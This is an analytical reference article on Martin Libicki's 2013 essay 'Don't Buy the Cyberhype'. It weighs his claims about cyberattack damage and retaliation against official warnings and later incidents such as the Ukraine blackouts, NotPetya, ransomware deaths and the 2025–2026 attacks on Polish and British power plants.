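# Martin Libicki's "Don't Buy the Cyberhype" (Foreign Affairs, 2013)

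## The essay and the warnings it answered

"Don't Buy the Cyberhype" is an essay by Martin C. Libicki, an American defense analyst, about the danger of a large cyberattack on the United States. *Foreign Affairs* published it on August 14, 2013, after a year of public warnings from the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and the general in charge of US Cyber Command. Libicki thought that officials in Washington overrated the danger. He also thought that a rash American response could make the harm far worse, an argument he set out at greater length elsewhere.

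Libicki belonged to the defense research world he was criticizing. He was a senior management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US military, and a visiting professor at the US Naval Academy. RAND published his book *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* in 2009. He had already taken the essay's position eight months earlier in *Cyber Operations Can Supplement a War, but They Cannot Be the War* (2012), where he complained of "hand-wringing" and pointed out that nearly twenty years of predictions had passed without a single death from a cyberattack.

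Only about the first half of the essay is free to read. RAND posted it on its website on August 16, 2013, but that copy breaks off early in a section called "Calculating Cyber Risks", just after Libicki names Iran as the opponent most likely to bring computer networks into a conflict with the United States. RAND refers readers to *Foreign Affairs* for the rest. The best guides to the rest of his argument are a longer chapter he wrote in late 2013 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and his testimony to Congress in March of that year. The chapter repeats much of the free half, in places word for word, so it probably resembles the second half too, but claims that appear only in the chapter can't be assumed to be in the essay.

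### Attack and espionage

US intelligence agencies divide cyberthreats into attacks and espionage. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, defined both in his written threat assessment for 2013, included in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Current and Future Worldwide Threats* (2014). A cyberattack is an operation "intended to create physical effects or to manipulate, disrupt, or delete data". Cyberespionage is intrusion into a network to access sensitive diplomatic, military or economic information. Because spies copy data and leave everything running, victims often take months or years to notice, as Libicki notes in the part of the essay that RAND reposted.

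Clapper's examples of cyberattacks range from flooding a website with traffic, so that customers temporarily cannot reach it, to wrecking a power turbine and causing a days-long outage. An official can therefore report in good faith that cyberattacks happen all the time, even though nobody has yet seen the kind that worried Washington most, a major attack on critical infrastructure (the systems a society depends on, such as electricity, banking, pipelines and emergency calls).

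Spies and attackers also break into systems by the same methods. Libicki explains in the Cato Institute chapter that in a serious attack, the attacker first breaks in and plants malicious code, then sets it off later. A power company that finds an intruder in its network therefore cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether someone was preparing a blackout or copying files.

### The warnings

The best-known phrase of the period came from Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, who warned business executives in New York on October 11, 2012, of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". His speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), defined this as "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life". *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (Garamone, 2012) reported that he had used the phrase many times before, including in testimony to Congress. In the New York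 speech, he gave his reasons at length.

Panetta had three recent developments in mind. Someone had flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, on a scale and at a speed that he called unprecedented. Two months before the speech, a virus named Shamoon had overwritten the data on more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and a similar attack on the Qatari energy company RasGas followed within days. He also said that foreign intruders had got into the computers that run American chemical, electricity and water plants. He warned that such intruders might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate a city's water, or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

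The first two cases are well documented, but they fall far short of Pearl Harbor. According to Clapper's assessment, printed by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Aramco attack hit the company's business network but did not impair production, and the flooding of the banks' websites did not alter customers' accounts. The third development bears most directly on physical destruction, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check because Panetta spoke of "specific instances" and named none. His worst case also depended on several attacks on infrastructure at once, combined with a physical attack on the country. An enemy who did that would be starting a war by anyone's definition, with hacking as one of its weapons.

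Panetta also asked his listeners to support the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, then stalled in Congress, and baseline standards for power plants, water treatment facilities and gas pipelines. He said that too few companies had invested in even basic security, and called the present "a pre-9/11 moment". His campaigning for the bill helps to explain why he dwelt on the worst case, though it does not make his evidence wrong.

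The Pearl Harbor comparison belongs to the debate around Libicki's essay. It does not appear in the freely available half of the essay or among the warnings he collects at the start of his Cato Institute chapter. Those warnings come from Janet Napolitano, the head of Homeland Security, who thought in early 2013 that a "cyber 9/11" could happen "imminently"; Robert Mueller, director of the FBI, on the prospect that the cyberthreat would overtake terrorism; and Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who in 2011 counted cyber as one of two existential threats, along with nuclear weapons. Libicki also quotes Panetta's New York speech in the chapter, but for its claim that the Pentagon had become better at tracing attackers rather than for the Pearl Harbor comparison.

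### What Clapper ranked first

Clapper is the first official Libicki names in the essay. Libicki writes that in March 2013 Clapper "ranked cyberattacks as the greatest short-term threat to U.S. national security". On March 12 Clapper (2013), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, told senators that the year's statement "leads with cyber" and that it was hard to overemphasize the subject's significance, but he did not use Libicki's phrase in those opening remarks. Libicki seems to have inferred the ranking from the order in which Clapper took up the threats. The Pentagon's own news service drew a similar conclusion, running its report, by Garamone (2013), under the headline *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*.

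"Cyber", however, covered espionage, crime and disputes over Internet governance as well as attacks. Clapper's written assessment of attacks was restrained. The agencies saw only a "remote chance", over the next two years, of a major attack on infrastructure that would cause long-term, wide-scale disruption, such as a regional power outage. They reasoned that most hostile groups and states lacked the necessary skills, including the ability to do physical damage and to defeat safeguards such as manual overrides. Russia and China had the skills but were unlikely to use them outside a military conflict or a crisis that they thought threatened their vital interests. The agencies also warned that less skilled attackers might get into poorly protected networks, and that even a crude attack could spread further than intended because of a mistake or an unexpected connection.

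Some reporters noticed at the time that the "remote" judgment didn't match the headlines. GBH's *Is all the talk about cyberwarfare just hype* (2013) quoted it and described the written testimony of General Keith Alexander, the head of Cyber Command, as similarly reassuring.

On the likelihood of a major attack on critical infrastructure, the intelligence agencies were much closer to Libicki's view than to that of the people he was arguing against. This makes the opening of his essay awkward, because it says that most of Washington seems to believe such an attack is inevitable and offers Clapper's ranking as the first piece of evidence. Libicki's Cato Institute chapter ties the ranking even more firmly to the disruption or destruction of infrastructure.

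### The "greatest transfer of wealth"

Libicki next quotes Alexander, who headed both Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Alexander called "cyber exploitation" of American corporate computers the "greatest transfer of wealth in world history". He had been using the phrase, usually without "world", since at least July 2012, when he spoke at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He applied it to the theft of intellectual property, both in *Cybercom Chief*, a Pentagon news report from October 2012, and in Carrier Management's (2013) account of a Reuters conference the following May.

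Stealing designs and business plans is espionage under the government's own definitions, and Alexander described it that way too. When a senator asked him in March 2013 at what point a Russian or Chinese attack on the power grid would become an act of war, he replied that what the United States was seeing from those countries was "essentially espionage, and theft of intellectual property is not an act of war" (The Washington Times, 2013). He warned about attacks separately. In July 2012 he said that the capability for destructive attacks on critical infrastructure already existed (Garamone, 2012, *NSA chief discusses challenges, opportunities of cyberworld*). At the Reuters conference he predicted that disruptive and destructive attacks would get worse, and that the theft would too unless the country acted.

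The numbers behind the phrase were shaky. Raw Story's *NSA chief hackers causing the greatest transfer of wealth in history* (2012) recorded the ones he gave in July 2012:

- $250 billion a year in intellectual property theft from American companies, according to Symantec
- $114 billion a year in cybercrime worldwide, or $388 billion with lost working time included, also from Symantec
- $1 trillion spent around the world on repairing the damage, according to McAfee

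Both firms sell security software. Only the first figure measures theft of intellectual property from the United States; money spent on repairs is a cost, but it does not go to thieves. A Pentagon advisory panel cited an estimate of "hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions" for intellectual property lost through hacking. That estimate may differ in scope from Symantec's, but the gap between them is enormous. In his assessment, Clapper gave no total and called the value of what spies had taken very difficult to quantify.

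In his December 2012 article, which RAND also reposted, Libicki wrote that "espionage is not war" and that talk of Chinese cyberespionage as the most serious threat to the US economy was grossly exaggerated. He argued that the owner of a stolen file still has it, and that a thief without the surrounding know-how may not be able to do much with it. He therefore knew the difference between espionage and attack, yet he opens the essay with the supposed inevitability of an attack on infrastructure, cites Clapper's ranking, and then presents Alexander's complaint about theft as if it were evidence of the same fear. Alexander may well have exaggerated the harm from theft, but the absence of blackouts is not evidence that he did.

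### The nuclear response

The third warning in the essay came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent advice and does not speak for the Pentagon. Its task force on cyberthreats had 24 members and worked for eighteen months. Its report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), is dated January 2013 and became public at the end of February, according to the Arms Control Association's *Study Sees Cyber Risk for U.S. Arsenal*. The task force wrote that the country could manage cyber risk by combining better defenses with deterrence, which means convincing a would-be attacker that the harm from attacking will outweigh the gain. Libicki quotes the words "a nuclear response in the most extreme case", which appear in the report inside a parenthesis, after "up to", as the upper limit of that deterrence.

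The task force sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two exploit known weaknesses, those in the middle two can discover new ones, and those in the top two can spend years and billions of dollars creating weaknesses, for instance by tampering with computer chips before delivery. Only a few countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had reached the top. The task force did not believe anyone could fully defend a system against these attackers. It argued that the United States would therefore have to deter them, which required weapons that would still work after an attack had begun. The members had reason to doubt that most American weapons would, because small Pentagon teams playing the enemy in exercises, using tools anyone could download, had disrupted their opponents so badly that the organizers typically had to start again without the hacking.

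The task force used "the most extreme case" to mean what it called an existential cyberattack, one so damaging that the government might lose control of the country. It wanted a limited force of bombers, submarines and missiles, protected from hackers, along with offensive cyber capabilities, partly to give a president "options beyond a nuclear-only response". It conceded that tracing an isolated attack can be slow and difficult, but argued that one large enough to do the country real harm would leave clues.

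Libicki quotes the Defense Science Board report fairly, but his essay leaves out the report's intermediate options. The weaker part of the report is its step from military networks to national collapse. The exercises were good evidence that hackers could cripple American forces, but the task force had only a scenario for an existential attack on civilian life. It thought preparing for one was prudent because nobody could be sure how the threat would develop.

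### Two claims

Libicki answered these warnings with two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a major cyberattack would probably do less damage than officials say. In the open half of the essay, he grants that the risk is real but argues that "the perception of that risk is far greater than it actually is". He puts the direct damage at anywhere from nothing to tens of billions of dollars and expects few direct casualties.

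The other claim, that the American response may matter more than the attack, does not appear in the open half of the article. Libicki makes both claims in the Cato Institute chapter, where he writes that the damage could be serious but is unlikely to be catastrophic, though a "hasty and ill-considered overreaction" could magnify it considerably. He had urged similar caution on a House subcommittee on March 21, 2013, at a hearing titled *Cyber Attacks: An Unprecedented Threat to U.S. National Security* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2013).

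Either claim could be true without the other, since a country might respond to a devastating attack with an even more damaging mistake, or ignore a trivial attack. How far the first claim contradicts the official warnings depends on the official. Clapper had already called a major attack on infrastructure a remote prospect in the near term. Panetta and the Defense Science Board were describing the worst that could happen, while Libicki was mostly writing about what was likely. His main evidence was that no such attack had occurred in the 21 years since the Internet opened to the public. This is good evidence that an attack was unlikely, but much weaker evidence of what Russia or China might do in a war.

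## How much damage a cyberattack could do

Libicki's case that officials overrate the damage rests on five premises, all in the half of the essay that RAND reposted. He wrote that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack, and that only one alleged attack had crippled critical infrastructure, by causing local power outages in Brazil. Neither claim still holds as written. He also wrote that no attack of the kind officials feared had come in 21 years of public Internet access, and that direct damage from a major attack would run from zero to tens of billions of dollars. Both of these claims still hold. His fifth premise, that scrambled bank records would probably not start a run on the banks, has never been properly tested.

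### Deaths

Libicki left open the possibility that cyberattacks could kill people indirectly. He wrote that such casualties would depend on things like whether the attack disabled the emergency number 911 and left callers with no other way to reach help. People have since died in a similar way, when criminals disabled hospitals' computers with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

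In September 2020 ransomware disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. The evidence is stronger for a death in London. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several of the city's hospitals, and a year later King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Such deaths are hard to identify individually. Researchers at the University of Minnesota statistically analyzed the records of patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, and estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 of these patients from 2016 to 2021.

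Libicki states the premise more strongly in the Cato Institute chapter, where he expects cyberattacks to be several orders of magnitude less deadly than terrorism with conventional explosives. He gives the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, as a typical terrorist attack. No single ransomware attack has killed nearly that many, but the Minnesota estimate of deaths from all ransomware attacks together is about the same.

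### Brazil and the power grid

The Brazilian case was doubtful well before Libicki used it. In November 2009 the CBS program *60 Minutes*, citing six unnamed sources, blamed hackers for a blackout in the state of Espírito Santo. The blackout had begun on September 26, 2007, lasted two days and affected 3 million people. Soares (2009), in *Brazilian Blackout Traced to Sooty Insulators, Not Hackers*, reviewed reports from the utility, the grid operator and the regulator, and found nothing to support the story. Soot from burning fields had built up on the insulators of high-voltage lines during eight months without rain. The regulator fined the utility, Furnas, $3.27 million for failing to maintain the insulators.

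A Brazilian security official also told reporters that the country's grid controls were not directly connected to the Internet. This is weaker evidence than the soot, since hackers have damaged machinery in a plant that had no Internet connection. Soares acknowledged that a cascading blackout often has several causes. But the hacking story had spread widely on little evidence. A CIA official had said that hackers caused blackouts abroad, but had not named a country, and in May 2009 President Obama told an audience that cyberattacks had "plunged entire cities into darkness".

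Libicki calls the attack "alleged" in the essay and "disputed" in the chapter, which is more careful than Obama was. Still, in an essay against hype he repeated a story that Brazilian investigators had contradicted years earlier. He would have done better to leave it out, because his count of crippled infrastructure would then have been zero. (The chapter also describes the flood of traffic that knocked many of Estonia's public and private services offline in 2007, so the count depends on what "crippled" means.)

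Two attacks in Ukraine showed that a cyberattack can cause a blackout. On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Almost a year later, malicious code at a substation outside Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. The United States and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2015 the companies restored power by sending workers to close the breakers by hand, the kind of manual override that Clapper's agencies had counted on in their 2013 assessment.

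The best-known American case is the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The ransomware hit the company's business computers, not the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and kept it shut for five days. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, and filling stations in the Southeast ran dry. Many people would call that crippled infrastructure, and a criminal gang seeking money was able to cause it.

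Attackers have since gone after power plants more directly, with little effect on customers. On December 29, 2025, they struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar installations and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. Paganini (2026) reported in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* that the attackers disrupted communications, but electricity generation and heat supply continued. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a second, more successful attack from the same month, in which hackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators reacted quickly enough that nobody lost heat.

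In July 2026, a cyberattack that reports linked to Iran took a small British power plant offline for four days. The attack had no noticeable effect on the national electricity supply, according to accounts collected in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026).

The blackout in Caracas on January 3, 2026, is harder to classify. It came as American forces arrived to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have". SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* recounts that US officials then told *The New York Times* that a cyberattack had cut the power. *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) reports that most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighborhoods near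 the base where the Americans seized Maduro had none for three days. Videos and photographs show serious physical damage to at least three substations, which Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, takes as a sign that hacking was only part of the operation. If so, the blackout fits Libicki's earlier argument that cyber operations can supplement a war but cannot make up a whole war by themselves.

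False alarms like the Brazilian one still happen. On November 26, 2026, parts of several Israeli cities lost power, and the electric company blamed a short circuit in the feed to a generating unit (Cohen, *You Too? Unusual Power Cuts over Wide Areas*, 2026, in Hebrew). Two days later, Industrial Cyber Brief told power companies to "act today" in *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026). The article relied on an Indian newspaper report, apparently about the same outage, that gave no confirmed attacker or method.

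### Twenty-one quiet years

The third premise is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws from it. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 5 percent every year, a country would have about a one in three chance of getting through 21 years without one, and a 64 percent chance of suffering at least one in the next twenty years. The lack of such an attack up to 2013 therefore couldn't show who was right, Libicki, who thought one unlikely, or an official who thought one would come sooner or later. Thirteen more years have passed without the kind of long, widespread outage that Clapper's agencies described. At 5 percent a year, the chance of going all 34 years without an attack would be about one in six, so the record now favors Libicki somewhat more.

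The calculation assumes that the odds are the same every year, but they have surely changed. In the 1990s few power stations had controls that an outsider could reach, and few governments had hackers who could have used them, so the early years should count for less. Libicki was more modest in the Cato Institute chapter, where he wrote that "prior absence is no proof." He concluded only that it might be premature to call a major attack inevitable, and the evidence easily supports that conclusion.

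Russia's war in Ukraine is a better test than the passing of time, because it shows how a capable attacker with strong reasons to cause blackouts tries to cause them. Russia has mostly used missiles and drones. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in December 2026, while Russian strikes were causing long outages in Kyiv, pro-Russian hackers took down the website that residents used to follow the outages. The war doesn't settle what would happen to the United States, because a country that can hit a power station with a missile has less need to hack it, and few of America's enemies could bomb power stations on the US mainland.

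### Why Stuxnet was exceptional

The strongest evidence against Libicki in 2013 was Stuxnet, malicious code that proved software could break machinery. The United States and Israel probably wrote it. In late 2009 and early 2010, it made centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, spin at erratic rates until they failed. According to the chapter, it destroyed as much as 10 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity.

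Libicki argues in the chapter that the conditions at Natanz would be hard to find again. Two of the world's most skilled states were attacking a country with little experience of complex industry and almost no outside help. Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws the software's maker has not yet patched, while even the most sophisticated attacks usually use one. Because nobody had ever broken anything this way before, the Iranians could blame the failures on parts of doubtful quality while the code kept running. Later victims would know to suspect a cyberattack. Libicki also found it hard to think of many other targets whose destruction would so clearly benefit an attacker, and more than three years had passed without a "Stuxnet II".

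Attacks that physically wreck equipment have stayed rare, but Libicki's argument is about attacks of that kind. The attackers who hit Ukraine's electricity companies in 2015 only switched equipment off. They used stolen passwords and the companies' own control software, and did not need zero-day exploits. Many more people could carry out such an attack, but it is also much easier to undo, because an opened breaker can be closed again.

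Libicki makes a similar point against the worst predictions, in which Americans starve or die of disease after years without electricity. He writes in the chapter that to keep the power off that long, an attacker would have to break equipment that takes a long time to repair, such as transformers, few of which the United States makes. He calls the step from Stuxnet to destroying the North American grid "a much longer leap", and nobody has made it yet.

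### The dollar range

Libicki's range is so wide that the forecast could hardly be wrong. He narrows it a little by saying that the upper end would take a broad power outage "or something of comparable damage". The blackout of August 2003 was not caused by an attack, but it gives an idea of the scale. It cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and official estimates put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. An attack that cost several tens of billions would have to cut power to more people or for longer.

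The most expensive cyberattack since the essay was published began in June 2017, when Russian hackers slipped destructive code, later named NotPetya, into Ukrainian tax software. The code spread into the networks of multinational companies and ruined their computers. The shipping company Maersk alone estimated its loss at up to $300 million. In a 2020 note for the Cato Institute, Libicki put the total cost of cleaning up at $5 billion to $10 billion and pointed out that no attack of that size had followed. In February 2024, a ransomware attack stopped operations at Change Healthcare, which processes payments for a large share of American medicine. Its owner, UnitedHealth, reported costs of about $3 billion from the attack that year.

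The range therefore holds, but a more specific estimate in Libicki's Cato Institute chapter now looks too low. He estimates that an Iranian attack that wiped hundreds of thousands of American computers and disrupted some emergency dispatch services would probably do less than $1 billion in total damage. NotPetya did much the same kind of harm, and by his own later figure it cost at least five times as much. Part of the gap may be because NotPetya hit companies all over the world, but Libicki probably also underestimated how much a company loses when all its computers stop at once.

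Ordinary faults can cost as much as the worst attacks. In November 2026 outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network failure grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The companies and the government saw no sign of a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the month's losses to the US economy at more than $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). That is within the range of Libicki's estimate for NotPetya, and it is hard to call either loss a national catastrophe.

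### Bank runs

In the essay, Libicki grants that an attack could do more harm indirectly if people lost confidence in the banks, but he doubts that scrambled records would be enough to cause that. In the chapter, he separates disruption, when customers can't reach their money for a while, from corruption, when the records themselves are wrong. Disruption doesn't worry him. He points out that the NASDAQ stock exchange halted trading for three hours on August 22, 2013, eight days after *Foreign Affairs* published the essay, without setting off a wave of selling. Later disruptions have had similar results. A software bug that delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 sent "jitters" through the financial system, in the words of Grantham-Philips and colleagues, before the bank fixed it.

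Libicki is more cautious about data corruption in the chapter than in the essay. He writes that depositors would probably begin to doubt the safety of their money if, say, hackers reduced their balances to zero, but he doubts that hackers could do it. He argues that anyone able to lower one customer's balance could presumably raise another's, and asks why, in that case, more state hackers don't go into business for themselves.

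North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, an example Libicki gives in his 2020 note, and went on to rob cryptocurrency businesses. These thefts support his view that people with such access would rather steal. That reasoning does not cover attackers who want only to destroy, as those at Aramco did. Wiping a bank's records is easier than forging them convincingly, though a bank with good backups could restore wiped records. No attacker has yet corrupted a large bank's accounts on a scale that would show how depositors react.

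### Attackers and defenders

All of this evidence comes from the past, and Libicki raises the worry that as everything comes to depend on computers, damage that is impossible today might become inevitable tomorrow. He answers in the essay that defenses are growing along with the threat. Attackers and defenders are both getting more skilled. States take cyberattacks more seriously as weapons, and potential victims are more alert to them. There is more bandwidth both for flooding a website with traffic and for absorbing the flood. The chapter adds that software is getting more complex, which creates more places for flaws, but so are security systems, which gives an attacker more layers to get through.

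The answer is incomplete, because if attackers improve faster than defenders, the danger grows even though both are improving. In the free half of the essay, Libicki gives the bad news that Iran had begun to see cyberwar as a deniable way to hit easy targets, and the good news that software companies were rethinking the designs that made attacks possible. He does not say there which was moving faster. In the chapter he makes a large concession, writing that the bad news "is becoming a reality at a greater speed than the good".

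Libicki thought defenders could do something about cyberattacks. The Cato Institute chapter recommends writing software with fewer flaws, managing systems better (such as by giving each user only the access the job requires) and using tools that detect an attack in progress. *The Cyberskeptics*, a Cato Institute reading list, mentions similar measures in its one-sentence summary of the essay, so they probably also appear in the essay's closed half. He thought it more useful to tell software makers about flaws than to share intelligence with potential victims. He was wary of the mandatory standards that Panetta wanted because he expected them to become a fixed set of rules that ignored the differences between industries.

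In the chapter, Libicki also calls for resilience, a system's ability to keep working, or recover quickly, when part of it fails. Removing flaws makes a successful attack less likely, while resilience limits the damage, for example by keeping a failure at one power plant from spreading across the grid, as failures did in 2003. When the British grid lost a small plant in July 2026, the failure did not spread. The Polish attacks also showed why system management matters. The hackers reached the smaller heating plant through a private mobile network, which companies use to connect remote equipment, because a faulty setting let any device on the network connect to any other. CERT Polska found the same setting at many other Polish organizations. Libicki predicts that attackers would find such "lagging sheep" even in a country that protects most of its critical systems well.

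AI has since made it faster to find software flaws, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that this helps attackers more than defenders, at least for now. AI has helped defenders find serious flaws in Java and in PHP, the language behind many websites, but fixing flaws in a hurry causes other problems. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on PHP patches, after which some systems did not restart. They also cite a Google report that hackers use AI to work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs, which puts anyone slow to install the patch at risk. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told them that AI was "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. In *Beneath the Surface* (Harding, Withers and colleagues, 2026), Caleb Withers, a researcher at the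 Center for a New American Security, offers a possible reason, which is that it is obvious when an exploit has worked. The effect on the number of attacks is less clear. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, found that ransomware gangs had listed about 40 percent more victims in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, while one count of data breaches for the first half of the year fell by about 10 percent. Experts told Stevenson that AI was making familiar methods cheaper and quicker rather than creating new kinds of intrusion. Poorly defended hospitals and small power plants are most at risk from this.

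## How a response could turn a cyberattack into a war

Libicki made his second claim, about the danger of a rash American response, in the Cato Institute chapter and in testimony he gave twice in March 2013. He testified on March 20 at the hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threats from China, Russia, and Iran* (2013), and on March 21 before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *Managing September 12th in Cyberspace* (Libicki, 2013), as the testimony is titled, condenses his recent RAND report, *Crisis and Escalation in Cyberspace*, into seven pieces of advice. The chapter applies much of the same advice to an imagined attack from Iran.

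### An attack from Iran, or from someone else

In the chapter's scenario, the United States and Israel are threatening to stop Iran's nuclear program by force when someone carries out a major cyberattack on American infrastructure, wiping hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupting some emergency dispatch services. US officials say the attack has all the marks of Iranian work. Libicki rated Iran a "middling" power in cyberspace, so he expected it to hit many poorly protected systems at once.

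Libicki had grounds for picking Iran. US officials linked it to the Aramco attack, which resembled the one on RasGas, and to attacks in which a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters flooded American banks' websites. In May 2013 officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that Iranian hackers had gained access to software that might let them manipulate oil or gas pipelines, though they had not used it to do any damage. Iran denied all of this. Ilan Berman of the American Foreign Policy Council, who testified alongside Libicki at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, saw the attacks as demonstrations of what Iran would do if the nuclear dispute became a war. He said China and Russia mostly stole information, whereas Iran was building the ability to retaliate.

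Libicki suggests that Iran might launch a bigger attack to show that nobody could strike it with impunity. It might also hope to disrupt American military preparations, but military systems are harder to hack than civilian ones, so a more realistic aim would be to distract leaders in Washington and make their allies hesitate. Or it might want to draw an air strike away from its nuclear sites and toward the places its hackers worked from.

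Even in the middle of such a crisis, the attacker might not be the Iranian government. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, could carry out the attack as a favor and hire Russian criminals for part of the job. A faction in Tehran that feared a nuclear deal could do it to provoke an American reaction that would make a deal politically impossible. One of Iran's enemies, or a state that wanted to distract Washington while it made trouble elsewhere, could mount a false-flag attack that looked like Iran's work. Quick retaliation against Iran would give several of these suspects what they wanted.

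### Finding the attacker and proving it

Libicki expected attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack and who ordered it, to get easier over the following days and weeks. It could be almost immediate if American spies were watching Iranian networks at the time, and fairly fast if the attackers reused software or Internet addresses from earlier attacks. Careful attackers could delay it for months by building their tools on computers cut off from the Internet and using methods they had never tried before. A false-flag attack is also difficult, because the attacker must know Iran's methods as well as American intelligence does, and a copy that is too perfect may look suspicious.

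When "Don't Buy the Cyberhype" appeared in 2013, nobody had yet exposed a serious cyberattack as a false flag. In April 2015, hackers posing as an Islamic State group called the Cyber Caliphate knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. About two months later, investigators pointed to Russian hackers instead. In February 2018, malicious code disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its writers had planted clues pointing to North Korea, but within about two weeks US officials were blaming Russian military intelligence. Neither deception lasted long, which suggests that false flags are hard to keep up, but a government that insisted on responding within days might have punished the wrong party.

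Libicki replies in the chapter to Panetta's claim of better attribution by arguing that proving something to yourself differs from proving it to others. Americans accept that al Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks, but he notes that this was a minority view in Islamic countries. Syria's use of chemical weapons in 2013 was hard to prove to people who opposed punishing Syria, even though United Nations inspectors reached the site. Libicki could not imagine neutral inspectors getting the same access to hacked American computers, because intelligence agencies would want to protect their sources and companies the details of their systems. Without evidence that outsiders could check, much of the world would see American retaliation as unprovoked. An Iranian government that wanted to look innocent would also have a reason to strike back, because accepting the punishment would amount to a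 confession.

### The case against haste

Libicki's first piece of advice in his prepared statement for the House Committee on Homeland Security is that calling a cyberattack an act of war "is not a conclusion, but a decision." If a neighbor's tanks are heading for the capital, he argues, the war has started whatever anyone calls it. A cyberattack cannot occupy a capital or overthrow a government, so the victim has time to ask what would most efficiently prevent more suffering. The answer might be war, or it might be disconnecting the equipment that the attackers got into. The first attack is over by then, so retaliation could only prevent the next one, which may well be smaller if the victims have learned from the first.

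Libicki also argues that cyberwar leaves time for deliberation. Computers work in nanoseconds, but retaliation is meant to change the minds of the people who give the orders, and people don't change their minds that quickly. A country also doesn't have to strike first, as it might in a nuclear crisis, because a first strike cannot disarm the other side's hackers.

In the first hours, a victim may not know whether it has been attacked. Libicki questions some forms of "active defense", in which a victim attacks the networks that seem to be directing the intruders. The victim would then have to tell an attack from a software fault or ordinary espionage within seconds. The outages of November 2026 show how easy it would be to get this wrong. Schneier (2026), in *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, wrote that people "should be forgiven for suspecting a coordinated cyberattack".

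Libicki's fourth point in the testimony was that a government that describes cyberattacks as a national calamity creates public demand to do something when one comes, even when the best course is to do very little. He gave Clapper's ranking of the threat as an example. Red lines have the same drawback. They may deter an attacker, but if they fail, the government must either carry out its threat or weaken all its other threats, possibly before it knows who was responsible. Patrick Meehan, the subcommittee's chairman, had opened the hearing by saying that the United States must make its red lines clear to Iran and "respond accordingly" if Iran stepped up its intrusions.

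Libicki recommends playing down an attack after it happens. By treating it as a nuisance and continuing its policies, Washington would defeat both an attacker who wanted to frighten it out of a policy and one who wanted to goad it into something foolish, without having to know which it faced. The argument is clever, but it does not cover every motive he gives Iran. If the attack had slowed down a military deployment, it would have worked however calmly the president spoke. A president would also find it hard to be dismissive if people had died waiting for an ambulance.

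### Las Vegas rules

If the United States did retaliate, Libicki wanted it to consider keeping the fight inside computer networks, an approach he called "Las Vegas rules" because what starts in cyberspace stays there. The White House's 2011 cyberspace strategy, however, reserved the right to answer hostile acts with "all necessary means", including military ones, and an unnamed officer said that if someone shut down the American power grid, "maybe we will put a missile down one of your smokestacks." The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts of how the laws of war apply to cyberspace, also allowed physical force in response to a cyberattack of comparable consequence. In Libicki's hypothetical example, one country scrambles another's military logistics records, which cost a billion dollars to repair, and the victim bombs a power plant worth about the same.

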